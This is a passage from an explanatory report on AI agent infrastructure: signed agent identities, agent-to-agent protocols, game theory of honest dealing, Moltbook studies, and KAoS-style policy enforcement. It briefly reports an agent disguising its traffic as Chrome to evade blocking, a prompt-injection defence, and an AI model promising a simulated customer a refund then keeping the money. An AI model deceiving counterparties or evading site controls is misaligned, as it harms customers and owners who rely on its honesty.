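Browsers and other programs usually identify themselves to a site with a line of text called a user-agent string, but the string can be false. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had designed the Comet browser to present its assistant's activity as coming from Google Chrome.

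A more reliable method uses digital signatures. Engineers at Cloudflare and other companies have been developing a standard called Web Bot Auth, which works roughly as follows for the train booking:

1. The company that operates the agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the railway, the company's software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers the railway's address and the time at which the signature expires.
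3. The railway's server fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server applies whatever rule the railway has chosen for that company's agents.

The signature names the railway and soon expires, so another site that obtained a copy could not use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere. The private key stays on the operator's machines, and the model doesn't need access to it, so the agent avoids the trouble that mobile agents had with keys.

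OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests by the summer of 2025, and Visa announced a related scheme for shopping agents that October. A signature identifies the company behind a request, but a shop needs further evidence to know whether a customer authorised the purchase or whether the agent is behaving well.

Technology may be the easier part of the problem. Operators have a reason not to identify their agents, because identified agents are much easier for a site to block. Ropes & Gray note that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant. Amazon replies that other companies' agents respect its right to control access. Operators will have more reason to identify their agents if sites offer something in return, such as faster service or fewer checks. Signatures and well-protected passwords could settle two of Amazon's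 complaints about Muse, but an agent that identified itself would still skip the personalised pages.

### The cost in lost usefulness

Every boundary also blocks some legitimate work, just as the missing payment company blocked the train booking. Zhang and Jiang give a formula for the value of a design that accounts for both the work boundaries block and the risks they reduce. It adds the benefits of the task, of wider reach and of being able to adapt later, then subtracts the costs of development, deployment and running the model, and the expected losses from risk. They have not estimated any of these quantities, and few others have measured how much legitimate work boundaries block.

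In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues defended against prompt injection by splitting the work between two models. The first wrote a short program from the user's request alone, before it could read any outside text. The second read the outside text but could not call tools. It could only supply values, such as a date or a price, for the program to use. The software also tracked where each value came from, so it could refuse to send private information to an address supplied by a stranger.

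The protected agent completed 77% of a set of everyday office tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The method works least well when outside text determines what the agent should do. The shop's agent could take the date of the trade fair from the organiser's email, but it could not simply carry out the organiser's instructions to exhibitors, because the program has to be written before the agent reads them.

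OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. After the July incident, it paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Some of that work was still on hold in late August. These rules apply during research. Once OpenAI's staff begin using a model, they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and the company relies more on training and monitoring. A model without any of this access would be safer but much less useful to them.

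A good boundary can also make an agent more useful. In 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent and reported that permission requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use. Commands confined to one folder and a few network addresses can do only limited damage, so a programmer doesn't need to approve each one.

How much useful work a boundary prevents also depends on how precisely someone can draw it. If the shop's owner adds the railway's payment company to the network list, the agent can finish the booking and gains access to only one more address. Giving the agent access to the whole internet would also let it finish the booking, but it could then send the shop's private information anywhere.

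## Relationships between agents

The network list that lets the furniture shop's agent reach a railway can also let it reach another company's agent. Suppose the shop buys timber from a sawmill every week, and each company has an agent handle the orders. The two agents have a peer relationship if they recognise each other from week to week, remember their past dealings and answer to different owners. In 2001, Bradshaw and colleagues found that such relationships were missing.

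To sustain a relationship, agents have to find each other and understand each other's messages. Each needs a lasting identity, so that the other can tell it from an impostor, and a memory of their past dealings. Each also needs a reason to deal honestly even when cheating would benefit it more. Since 2001, engineers have made far more progress on helping agents find and understand each other than on giving them a reason to be honest.

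### Finding a partner

In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu described how agents found each other in 1999. An agent searched a yellow-pages directory, which listed other agents by what they offered, then looked up the chosen agent's network address in a second directory. Designers had to compile and update both directories by hand, so most agents could deal only with others in the same closed system.

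The CoABS Grid, the military system that Bradshaw's group was extending, automated more of the work. An agent that joined the Grid sent a message to find directories on its local network. It then registered a description of itself, including its name, its organisation and the languages it understood. Other agents could search these descriptions or ask to be notified when a suitable agent registered. A search returned a small program that delivered messages straight to the chosen agent, so they did not have to pass through the directory.

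The directory listed each agent under a lease and dropped any agent that failed to keep renewing it. This kept the listings up to date, because crashed agents disappeared without anyone having to remove them. But the directory also dropped agents that were still running if they lost their network connection for longer than their lease. If this had happened to the sawmill's agent, the shop's agent would not have found it in the directory and might have started buying elsewhere. An agent could also advertise its performance, but the listings contained no independent record of how it had treated earlier partners.

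The main standard for dealings between agents in 2026 is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which Google announced in April 2025. A company using it publishes an "agent card", a file listing the agent's name, provider, skills, network addresses and accepted ways of logging in (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The card is normally at a standard place on the company's website, so another agent that knows the site's address can fetch it without consulting a directory.

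A2A is less help to an agent that needs timber and doesn't know any sawmills, because it defines no standard way to search a directory. Companies can build their own directories. A public one, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers that publish a card, but only 258 of the cards meet the specification. The Grid offered more help with searching than A2A does, though only to agents that had joined it. A card also has no lease, so it can stay on a website long after the agent has stopped working.

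The gap matters less than it would have in 2001, because a language-model agent can search the ordinary web for sawmills and read their pages as a person would.

### Understanding each other

Nwana and Ndumu divided communication into three parts. Agents need a way to send messages, which the internet already provided. They also need a common format for those messages and agreement on what the words mean.

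Researchers designed languages for messages between agents. The best known were KQML and FIPA ACL, in which every message began with its purpose, such as "ask", "tell" or "achieve". Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such languages in *Fetch.ai*. One part of an ordinary program can make another part run, but an independent agent can only ask another agent to act, and that agent may refuse.

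Nwana and Ndumu thought both languages were vague. FIPA ACL offered a great many message types, but they usually needed only a few in their own demonstrations. A more precise definition would not have helped much, because it would have used a kind of formal logic that the average designer didn't know.

They considered agreement on meaning the harder problem. The phrase "first leg", for example, has a clear meaning in travel but may mean something else in another business. An American "two-by-four" measures one and a half inches by three and a half, so an agent that took the name literally would order boards that didn't fit. Two agents could exchange well-formed KQML messages and still make this mistake, unless somebody had defined the term for both in advance. The Grid carried messages in any language, and the agents had to work out what the messages meant.

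Language models have made it much easier for agents to understand each other's terms. A model has usually been trained on text containing the term "two-by-four", and it can ask for clarification if the meaning is unclear. Agent2Agent (A2A) messages can therefore contain ordinary text, as well as files and structured data.

A2A standardises the stages of a task rather than defining words. When the shop's agent sends an order, the sawmill's agent can open a task with its own number and mark it as "working". If it needs to know whether to plane the boards, it changes the status to "input required", and the task waits for an answer. Eventually it marks the task as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu wondered whether researchers might do better to standardise only how agents collaborate, and A2A comes close to that.

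Many agents also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools and data. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* describes a customer-support agent that uses MCP to look up an account and then A2A to pass the case to a billing agent, which can issue a refund. By February 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software 97 million times a month and had published more than 10,000 servers that offer tools through it.

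A2A is also spreading. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) announced that companies were using it in supply chains, insurance, finance and IT. But the number of supporting organizations doesn't show how many agents deal with other companies' agents. A business that uses A2A to connect agents from three vendors still controls all three agents, just as the owner of the support agent and the billing agent probably controls both.

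### Keeping a name

The Grid's directory gave every agent a unique identifier, which told honest agents apart but couldn't stop one agent from posing as another. In 2001, Bradshaw and colleagues were still developing versions of the Grid's software that could verify a caller's identity.

Unsigned agent cards have the same weakness. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took in A2A in August 2026, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". If an attacker tricked the shop's agent into fetching a card with the sawmill's name and the attacker's network address, the agent would send its orders, and perhaps its payments, to the attacker.

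According to AI Central, A2A has let companies sign their cards since July 2025. The shop's agent can then check the sawmill's signature, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address. The sawmill's agent can also make the shop's agent log in before it accepts an order. A related payments protocol adds signed evidence that the user agreed to the purchase.

All of this depends on keeping the keys secret. Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed its agents' keys within days of opening in January 2026. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million keys, and anyone who took a key could post as the agent it belonged to. The site had to replace every key.

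Even if the signature is valid, the agent behind the card can change. The sawmill could switch the agent to a different model, delete its memory or tell it to bargain harder. People also leave companies and change their minds, but a company rarely replaces its whole sales staff overnight. The sawmill can do the equivalent with one configuration change.

### Remembering past dealings

A2A keeps some of a relationship's history. An identifier links related tasks and messages into one conversation, and an agent that has lost its task numbers can request a list of its tasks. The shop's agent can therefore resume an interrupted order, but the protocol doesn't record whether last month's boards were warped, so the agent has to save that in its own memory.

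A2A deliberately hides each agent's memory from the other. This protects both companies, since the shop would not want the sawmill to learn the highest price it would pay. But the agents' memories can then disagree without either agent being able to settle the matter from its own notes, as when the shop's agent has a note of a promised 5% discount and the sawmill's agent doesn't. A signed copy of the agreement would show what the sawmill promised, but not whether the boards were good.

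Both agents have to remember their past dealings for the relationship to work. If the sawmill's agent loses its records, it will treat the shop as a new customer, even though the shop's agent still trusts the sawmill as a supplier.

### When honesty pays

Memory alone doesn't make an agent honest. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, promised a simulated customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. An agent that cares only about its owner's profit will deal honestly if cheating would cost more later than it gains now. Game theorists study this trade-off with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

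Suppose that each week the sawmill can send good boards or bad ones, and the shop can pay in full or invent a complaint to avoid paying. The table gives the shop's profit first and the sawmill's second, in points:

| | Sawmill is honest | Sawmill cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Shop cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the companies deal only once, each company earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by being honest.

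Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose each agent deals honestly until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats in return. Let *δ* be the chance, after each deal, that there will be another. An agent that stays honest expects to earn

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*).

An agent that cheats earns 5 once and then 1 in every later deal, so it expects

5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Honesty pays at least as well when

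*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by cheating once. The bottom is the difference between successful cheating and mutual cheating.

For the relationship to continue, both agents have to keep their identities and memories. If each does so with a probability of 0.7, and the two are independent, both do so with a probability of only 0.49, and honesty just fails to pay:

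| Chance that each agent keeps its identity and memory | Chance that both do | Expected total from honesty | Expected total from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 70% | 49% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 64% | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 81% | 15.8 | 9.3 |

The limits that Bradshaw's group listed separately are connected, because an agent's partners have less reason to treat it well if people can easily terminate it.

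How often the agents deal with each other also matters. Suppose each has a 2% chance per week of losing its identity or memory. If they trade every week, there is a 96% chance that both are intact for the next deal, which is far above the threshold at which honesty benefits them. If they trade every six months, the chance is 35%, which is below the threshold.

Passing the threshold makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent that expects to be cheated still does best by cheating. Permanent retaliation also means that one mistake can end the relationship. If each agent has a 2% chance per deal of doing something that looks like cheating, this happens after about 25 deals on average. A more forgiving rule would keep the relationship going longer, but would also let a real cheat get away with more.

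### Do language models cooperate?

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with the same payoffs. The models, which could exchange messages and did not know when the game would end, cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15. An earlier version of the paper wrongly treated them as knowing the maximum number of rounds, which nobody had told them. The correction matters because agents that know which round is last have a reason to cheat in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start.

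A longer memory may make models less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), groups of two or three copies of the same model played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers let the models see between 0 and 80 past rounds and told them that another round was very likely (a 99% chance, for example). They found that seeing more rounds weakened the models' intention to cooperate. The calculation above doesn't explain this, since the chance of future dealings was the same. The reason may be that a longer record contains more old grievances. The seven models were fairly small or old, so newer ones may behave differently.

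Cooperation is harder when partners keep changing. *CoopEval* (2026) found that a reputation system, which let agents see how a partner had behaved before, was significantly less effective than repeated play between the same agents. Models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Contracts worked much better, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get every agent to cooperate, but a contract needs someone to enforce it.

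### Reputation and cheap names

Designers of agents have long relied on reputation. *Intelligent Software Web Agents* (Kirrane, 2021) retells a well-known story from the turn of the millennium about a woman, Lucy, whose mother needs physiotherapy. Lucy's agent looks for a therapist within 20 miles who accepts her mother's insurance and has a trusted rating of "very good" or "excellent". This assumes that somebody maintains ratings worth trusting.

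*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, explains why it is difficult to rely on reputation online. If a new name is free, someone with a bad reputation can discard the old one and come back as a newcomer. A cheat could earn 5 points in every deal by changing its name each time, if its partners trusted strangers.

The partners' best defence is to treat newcomers badly until they have earned trust, which Friedman and Resnick compared to paying dues. Suppose a newcomer has to be honest in one deal while its established partner cheats. An agent that cheats and comes back under a new name gains 2 points now, but earns 0 instead of 3 in its next deal. If there is a 90% chance of a next deal, the expected loss is 2.7 points, which is more than the agent gained by cheating.

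Honest newcomers have to accept the same initial losses. Each of these deals also earns the two agents a combined 5 points, instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had been honest. The total loss is small if agents stay for years but large if most partners are new.

Friedman and Resnick considered charging for names, which deters cheats but also keeps out newcomers who can't afford the fee. They also suggested names that each person could obtain only once. For agents, such a name would have to belong to the owner, because one person can start thousands of agents in an afternoon. Signed agent cards stop an impostor from using a sawmill's name, but a dishonest sawmill can still register a new web address and sign a new card.

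### Markets run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents represented customers and others represented businesses. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that served particular dishes and had free parking. It would search the listings, question the restaurants' agents, receive their proposals and pay for one. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so they could calculate how good each choice was.

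The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them ideal options, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. This weakens the reason to be honest, because a restaurant that wins customers by answering first gains little from serving them well, even if the customers' agents remember how they were treated. Agents in this market could not leave reviews, so the experiment did not test whether ratings would have helped.

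Agents may also keep dealing with a bad seller rather than punish it by leaving. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't, as in car repair. In some versions, including one in which sellers had reputations, customers' agents kept buying even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market. They also bought from fewer sellers than people had in an earlier experiment with the same rules.

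Newer research has found problems even in a simple market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put agents into a double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices. Human traders in such auctions usually settle on a price at which supply meets demand. The agents reached that price more slowly or not at all, and their markets were less efficient than human ones.

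### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook gave researchers a chance to study agents with different owners outside the laboratory. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that an owner installs on a computer. Every half hour or so, the agent downloads instructions from Moltbook's server and carries them out.

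Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote about 115,000 comments. Of those comments, 93.5% received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back at some point in only 19.7% of cases.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed Moltbook for 40 days and found even less exchange. The 1,151,825 links from one agent to another included 18,855 pairs in which each agent had responded to the other. Each pair accounts for two links, so agents returned 3.3% of links. The paper gives a range of 22–60% for human platforms, though the lowest figure comes from Twitter and counts followers instead of conversations. Some Moltbook accounts acted many times a second, too fast for any partner to keep up, which may partly explain the site's low rate.

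Few of the agents stayed long enough to form a relationship. Of the 53,809 that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped by the end of the study. This overstates how many stopped, because the researchers counted any agent that had been silent for two days, which could easily include one that still posted once a week.

In a longer study, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) also found rapid turnover. They compared six months of posts and comments from 183,565 Moltbook accounts with six months of Reddit in 2008. Tens of thousands of the Moltbook accounts were active for less than two weeks, and only hundreds for three months or more. Reddit kept far more of its users, and they were much more likely to answer each other.

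Moltbook's reputation scores were no help in choosing a partner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's score and its activity, and the agent with the highest score had posted only four times.

It is harder to say why the agents behaved this way. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the agents kept no memory between sessions. Di Ciocco and colleagues say that the agents' memory systems are generally unknown, which seems the safer claim, since each owner could set up an agent differently. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) points out that the lack of mutual exchange may come from the owners' instructions and the site's design rather than from the agents themselves.

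The site's instructions had a strong effect on agents. Agents ignored the advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting a step in the list. A step telling agents to answer anyone who had replied to them would probably have produced many more exchanges, though not necessarily better ones.

There is also some evidence of social behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026) tracked 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced those norms on others, but engaged in little real dialogue.

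Moltbook is only weak evidence that agents can't form relationships, because almost none of its agents had anything to gain from one. A shop that needs timber every week has a reason to maintain a relationship with its supplier, but an agent on Moltbook usually lost nothing if it never heard from another agent again.

### Teams under one controller

Most systems with many agents avoid these difficulties, because one person or company controls all of the agents:

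| What the agents need | In a team with one controller | Between independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| To find each other | The controller starts them and connects them | Directories, agent cards or a web search |
| To understand each other | The controller writes all their instructions | Shared protocols and ordinary language |
| Lasting identities | The controller assigns names | Signatures and logins |
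| A memory of past work | The agents can share files | Each keeps private records |
| A reason to be honest | The controller gives them one goal and can replace any of them | Future business, reputation or a contract |

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of work by agent teams built with seven different sets of software, and published them in 2025. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. They concluded that better models alone would not prevent all of these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly organised company.

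In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of failures, but much of that has little to do with relationships, because a single agent can make the same mistakes. The largest part, 13.2%, is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, and another 7.4% is an agent wandering off its task. Restarting a conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input add up to about 12%. Repeating steps the agent has already taken is more common than those four failures combined, at 15.7%.

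These figures suggest that the teams failed mostly because their members worked badly, and less often because of poor communication. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that one agent's output becomes another's input, so an unchecked error can spread down the whole chain of agents.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the best evidence that a very large team of agents can succeed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a foundation had offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in total.

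By 2001, the builders of the Grid had registered as many agents in a directory as worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the Navier–Stokes agents worked on their problem together. Their proof shows that collaborations of that size are possible.

All 10,000 agents worked for one company on one problem for less than four days, so the job doesn't show that independent agents can keep up a relationship. No agent had to find a partner in another company or win its business again the following month. A computer could also check the finished proof, so nobody had to trust an agent's claim that it was correct.

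### Do agents need relationships of their own?

The shop and the sawmill have a relationship as companies. They have legal names, bank accounts and written contracts that courts can enforce. If both replaced their agents tonight, they could give the new agents the old records and continue trading next week. An owner with a reputation to protect also has a reason to keep its agent honest, even if the agent would gain by cheating.

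Agents that work for established companies can therefore manage with much weaker relationships than Bradshaw's group had in mind. The lack of stronger ones matters more when agents choose strangers as partners and the sums are small. If the shop's agent pays an unknown agent two cents for a worthless delivery forecast, no one will go to court. The shop's agent can refuse to buy from that name again, but the seller can return under a new one within minutes.

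## Rules and services supplied by the environment

The shop's agent could get better at judging strangers to protect itself from sellers that keep changing their names, or somebody could run a register that gives each seller one lasting name. Bradshaw's group put much of their hope in remedies like the register, which improve the environment for every agent, including the less clever ones.

### Four levels of service

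Bradshaw and colleagues divided what a platform can do for agents into four levels:

| Level | What an agent gets | What the platform provides |
|---|---|---|
| Bare essentials | Whatever it can take | Ways to register, find other agents and send messages |
| Life support | Enough to survive | A guaranteed share of the machine, and saved execution state |
| Legal services | What it deserves | Explicit rules about rights and obligations, with enforcement |
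| Social services | Help when it needs it | Assistance for agents that get stuck |

In 2001 the CoABS Grid offered roughly the bare essentials. The group planned to add life support with NOMADS, which could limit an agent's use of a machine and save the agent's state. It also planned to add legal and social services with a system called KAoS.

Their magazine article of that year compares this plan to Thomas Hobbes's argument for government. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that without a common power to keep order, people would live in constant fear of one another, and their lives would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short", so they have good reason to give up some freedom to a ruler who can protect them all. An agent on a bare platform is in a similar position, because nothing stops other agents from using up the processor. If all the agents accept limits, each can have a guaranteed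 share of it.

The comparison is weaker for the owners of the machines. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth, so everyone gained from order. But a host has complete power over the agents it runs, and its owner can refuse them. The owner therefore has much less to gain from shared rules, which may be one reason so few sites installed agent platforms.

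### How an administrator writes a rule

A policy in KAoS is an explicit rule that administrators keep outside the agents' own code. In *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish authorizations, which permit or forbid an action, from obligations, which require an action or waive the requirement. Their example policy forbids agents at the headquarters of Arabello, a fictional country, from sending unencrypted messages to outsiders.

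1. The administrator opens a program with menus and chooses the agents, the action, the destination and the word "forbid". The menus list only actions that some enforcement software can intercept, so nobody can issue a rule that has no means of enforcement.
2. The program translates these choices into DAML, a language that lets software reason about categories such as "members of Arabello's headquarters". It adds a priority number, the time of the change and the place of enforcement, which here is the sender's end.
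3. A domain manager, the program responsible for a group of agents, checks the new rule against the existing ones and resolves any conflicts. It then approves the rule and sends it to the guards.
4. The guard on each host finds the enforcer for that type of action, a piece of software that can intercept it, and gives it the rule.
5. When an Arabello agent tries to send an unencrypted message to an outsider, the enforcer intercepts the attempt, compares it with its stored rules and blocks it.

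The agent doesn't have to understand or agree with the rule, so the method also works on faulty and hostile agents. If a host loses its connection to the central directory, its enforcers keep applying the rules they have but don't receive changes. When an enforcer lacks a detail, such as the destination of a message, it assumes that a ban applies and that a permission doesn't.

### When rules conflict

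Two rules conflict if one forbids what the other permits or requires, or if one waives what the other requires. KAoS ranks rules by priority number and date of last change, then removes only the conflicting part of the lower-ranked rule.

Suppose the furniture shop has ten agents, two of which handle its accounts. A general rule, *P*, permits all ten to send any message to anyone. A higher-ranked rule, *Q*, forbids the accounts agents to send unencrypted messages outside the shop. KAoS treats each rule as a set of combinations:

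*P* = {all ten agents} × {encrypted, unencrypted} × {inside, outside}

*Q* = {accounts agents} × {unencrypted} × {outside}

*P* covers 40 combinations of agent, message type and destination, and *Q* covers two of them. KAoS replaces *P* with three permissions that cover the other 38:

- The eight other agents may send any message to anyone (32 combinations).
- The accounts agents may send encrypted messages to anyone (4 combinations).
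- The accounts agents may send unencrypted messages inside the shop (2 combinations).

In general, if the lower-ranked rule is *A*₁ × … × *A*ₙ and the higher-ranked one is *B*₁ × … × *B*ₙ, replacement number *k* is

(*A*₁ ∩ *B*₁) × … × (*A*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *B*ₖ₋₁) × (*A*ₖ \ *B*ₖ) × *A*ₖ₊₁ × … × *A*ₙ,

where ∩ means "in both" and \ means "in the first but not the second". The replacements never overlap, and there are at most *n* of them. KAoS also keeps a link to the original rule, so it can restore the rule if the administrator later withdraws the ban.

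This procedure makes the rules consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the administrator gives the general permission the higher priority by mistake, KAoS trims the ban instead, and because the permission covers everything the ban covers, this removes the ban entirely. The administration program shows the result of each change, so an attentive administrator could catch the mistake.

### Why obligations are harder to enforce

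A guard can enforce a ban by intercepting an agent's attempt to take a forbidden action. It can't enforce an obligation this way, because an agent breaks an obligation by doing nothing, which leaves no attempt to intercept. Uszok and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to report its status every five minutes. The agent has done nothing wrong until the five minutes are up, and by then it is too late for any software to make the report on time.

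A monitor can detect that an agent's report is missing, but it can't tell from this alone whether the agent crashed, ignored the reporting rule or lost its network connection. If the agent crashes at a random moment between reports, the monitor detects the missing report two and a half minutes later on average. It can then try to diagnose and fix the problem, or punish the agent by reducing its permissions or publishing the failure to a reputation service.

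The group also planned "enablers", software that would help agents meet some obligations. An enabler could perhaps send a simple status report for an agent, but it couldn't do work that only the agent is programmed to do.

Designers can turn some obligations into bans. For example, a rule could forbid the manufacturer's stock agent from placing an order unless it has reported in the past five minutes, and a guard can check this when the agent tries to order. But the ban has no effect on an agent that has stopped trying to do anything, which is when the manager would most want a report.

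When the paper was written, KAoS could represent obligations and detect conflicts between them, but it enforced only authorizations. That left out much of what the group meant by legal services. A company that depends on another's agent needs that agent to keep its commitments as well as stay within its permissions.

### What the coalition experiment showed

The group tried out KAoS and NOMADS in the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX), a research programme that ran from February 2000 to October 2002 with 26 formal partners from the United States, Britain and Australia. The scenario was set in 2012, with a United Nations coalition trying to keep the peace in Binni, a fictional African country.

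*Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes two tests of life support. In the first, an agent belonging to Gao, a coalition member the others distrusted, used so much of a machine's capacity that other agents slowed down. A guard detected this and automatically lowered the agent's limits. In the second, enemy fighters threatened a surveillance aircraft whose computers were running observer agents. An administrator moved the running agents to a ground station, where they continued without losing their work.

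*Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment* (Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, 2003) describes the final demonstration, which involved about 20 organisations and more than 60 agents. Arabello joined the coalition at short notice and offered data from its submarine sensors. Arabello's policies let its agents report only on enemy submarines, and only to coalition agents. Australia sent sensor images in return, after software had lowered their resolution to hide how good the sensor was.

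Staff used a graphical tool to create an agent that translated Arabello's data into a format the Americans could use. In their final assessment, *The coalition agents experiment*, Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues say that this integration could have taken months without such tools. CoAX also connected a British and an American military planning system that had never worked together.

But the organisers wrote the script, including the attacks, so the guard stopped an attack that its designers had expected. They wanted to show that agents significantly improved a coalition's command system, but reported no comparison with a coalition working without agents. People also approved many of the steps. The last demonstration took two days, too short to test whether agents could run for years. Allsopp and colleagues listed the lack of robust, secure environments that give agents "life support" among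 the weaknesses still holding the technology back.

### Infrastructure for language-model agents

The case for improving agents' surroundings returned with language-model agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with and affect the world. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer whoever is driving, while training improves individual drivers. In 2002, the CoAX team had similarly likened policies to stop signs and highway patrol officers.

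Chan and colleagues divide this infrastructure by what it does:

- **Attribution** links an agent's actions to a person or company. It includes identifiers for agents and certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use.
- **Interaction** covers separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for people to review and reject actions, communication protocols, and devices that enforce agents' promises to each other.
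- **Response** covers reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions.

They leave out memory and computing power, which Bradshaw's group would have called life support and which hosting companies now sell. But one proposal resembles the social services of 2001. If an agent gets stuck in a loop, a system that monitors it could ask a person for help, so the agent wouldn't have to start again.

The purpose of these services has changed more than the list of them. Bradshaw and colleagues wanted to help agents survive and to protect their rights. Chan and colleagues mostly want to protect the people who deal with agents and to make sure that somebody is responsible for what an agent does. They note that an agent isn't a legal entity, so identifying it is of little use unless the identity can be traced to a person or a company.

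Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did not check the sites. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because dubious sites had more reason to seek it.

Some of these ideas work only if many companies adopt them. For example, an agent's identifier is useless to a shop that can't recognise it. But a company that reviews its own agents' actions benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same. This may explain why approval steps are already common in always-on agents while shops and AI companies are still arguing about identification.

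Separate channels for agents face a similar problem. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, a website could close its agent channel and keep serving people. But Chan and colleagues expected that agents would have less reason to use such a channel once they could handle ordinary web pages, and thought that encouraging its use might therefore be urgent. Perplexity's shopping assistant already navigates Amazon's ordinary pages.

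### Checking each action before it happens

The modern systems most similar to KAoS are programs that check a language model's tool calls before the harness carries them out. *NOMOS* (2026) describes one that turns a company's written policies into checks. For instance, an airline might have a policy that customers can't change the cheapest tickets.

Suppose a customer with an inflexible ticket persuades the airline's software agent to move the flight. The model outputs a call to the booking tool, and a check compares the call with facts gathered during the conversation. The check accepts facts only from tool results and what the customer wrote, never from the model's own claims. Even if the model has written that the ticket is flexible, the check blocks the call because the booking system's record shows that it isn't. The check takes microseconds and needs no further call to a model.

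Another policy *NOMOS* mentions requires the user's explicit confirmation before a destructive action. This turns an obligation into a ban, because the check can't make the agent ask for confirmation but can block the action until the user confirms.

Somebody still has to write the rules correctly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system in which a language model translates the policy document into formal rules and people review them. FORGE can also apply a rule across several agents. If one agent reads a confidential file and passes a summary to another, a rule can stop the second from sending it outside the company.

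Tests of such rules have had mixed results. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules that each specify when to check, what condition to look for and what to do if it holds. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases involving agents that write and run code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small, fixed checks can also help agents complete more tasks, because they stop an agent from silently corrupting a database in a way it can't repair. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that its own checks had no significant effect in a test of customer-service agents.

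These findings may be compatible. A check can help an agent only on tasks where it would otherwise have broken the rule being checked. If this happens in 5% of tasks and the agent recovers from half of the blocks, its success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points. A test with 100 tasks could easily miss a gain that small, because chance alone would often move the result by five points. A company might still want the check if the rare violation would be expensive.

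### Standards and liability

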